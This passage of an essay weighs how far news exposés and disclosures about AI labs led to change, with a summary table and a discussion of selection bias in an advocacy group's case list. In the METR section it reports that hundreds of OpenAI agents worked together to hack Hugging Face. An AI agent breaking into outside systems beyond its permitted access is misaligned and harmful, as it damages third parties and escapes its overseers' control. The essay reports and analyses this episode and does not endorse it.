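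The story had quite good evidence, with four sources and an internal message, so the silence was probably due less to weak sourcing than to nobody having an obvious power to act. Attorneys general could accuse Meta of endangering children under existing law, but a company generally has no duty to publish its economists' work. The harm was also indirect. If OpenAI withheld a gloomy forecast about jobs, a worker who later lost her job would never know that the forecast might have helped her prepare.

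The story may still have had effects that nobody outside OpenAI can see. For example, an executive might have approved a paper in January to avoid another embarrassing article.

### The METR report and Jacob Coxon's resignation

The disclosures that caused the greatest alarm in 2026 started with OpenAI itself, not a reporter. In July the company revealed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, and it later allowed METR to investigate. The Wall Street Journal reports that hundreds of agents had worked together on the hack, and that METR's findings laid the groundwork for "the first great national panic over AI safety".

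Jacob Coxon, then a researcher at Anthropic, called METR's report a shock. Days later, in September, he resigned and warned publicly that some AI researchers believed their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. The warning spread quickly online. The presenter Joel Rose said in NPR's *For reporters covering AI, keeping up with story is both tough* that Coxon had focused the world's attention on AI "unlike any other story before".

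News organisations brought Coxon's warning to a wider audience with wire reports, and helped people judge it with explainers and reporting on outside evaluators. Schillemans and Jacobs would call most of this coverage amplification. The post was already going viral, so it is impossible to say how far the warning would have spread without this coverage.

After the exposés, lab chiefs endorsed "pacing" the most advanced research, and Anthropic made its access agreement with METR. OpenAI ran a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research assessed its safety systems, although METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

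These events pass the timing test, but they are hard to attribute to Coxon alone. Staff at several labs had signed a letter over the summer calling for an international effort to slow AI down, so the idea of pacing was not new. The Information's story about Astra's design, the release of Astra, METR's report and Coxon's resignation also came within about two weeks, and any of them could have put pressure on a chief executive.

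Neither METR nor Coxon needed a newspaper to obtain the information, but both routes have limits that a leak does not. METR could investigate only what OpenAI let it see, and some OpenAI staff worried that it would not get enough access. Coxon gave up his job. If a lab has not invited outside investigators, an employee who wants to keep her job may have no better option than talking to a reporter.

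### Why successful stories don't give a success rate

| Disclosure | Explanation | Changed practice | Investigation | Law or penalty | Evidence that the story was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's chatbot rules (Reuters) | Meta called the passages an error | Meta removed them after Reuters' questions | Senate inquiry the next day | New Mexico order covers chatbots, but the case began earlier | Strong for the removal and the inquiry; weak for the order |
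| Sexual material on Grok (Washington Post) | None | X's restrictions came before the story | Already under way in several countries | None traced to the story | Very weak |
| Shortened safety tests (Financial Times) | OpenAI pointed to its new framework | No known return to longer tests | Unspecified scrutiny in Congress | None traced to the story | Weak |
| Economic research (WIRED) | None listed by AIWI | None visible | None visible | None visible | Nothing to explain |
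| METR's report and Coxon's resignation | Lab chiefs endorsed pacing | METR gained more access | Senators called for AI rules | None traced to the disclosures | Good for the disclosures together; unclear for news coverage |

The one success among the four exposés in this table is not a reliable guide to how often exposés work, because four stories are far too few and none of them was chosen at random.

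AIWI's larger collection has the same problem. Its introduction lists five consequences of anonymous disclosures: the French raid, Meta's revision, the attorneys general's letter, the Senate inquiry and scrutiny of OpenAI in Congress. Three of the five followed the same Reuters story, and the French investigation had started before either story that AIWI credits. For roughly half of its 16 cases, the only results AIWI lists are further coverage, criticism or damage to a company's reputation.

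Suppose reporters publish 100 exposés of AI labs, and ten lead to real change. An advocacy group then picks 16 of the exposés to show why insiders should speak up. It remembers the famous ones, so its list includes eight of the ten successes. Even if the group describes every case accurately, the list is misleading, because half the cases on it led to change, compared with one in ten of all the exposés.

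Some of the apparent successes may also have happened without the reporting. AIWI notes that after reports about the poor performance of a large Meta model, Llama 4 Behemoth, Meta hired a new head of AI and reorganised the division. A company whose model has failed has good reason to make such changes even without press coverage.

The bias can also make reporting seem less effective than it is. Meta removed its rules on romantic role-play when Reuters asked about them. If Reuters had then decided not to publish, the change would still have happened, but no list of successful exposés would include it.
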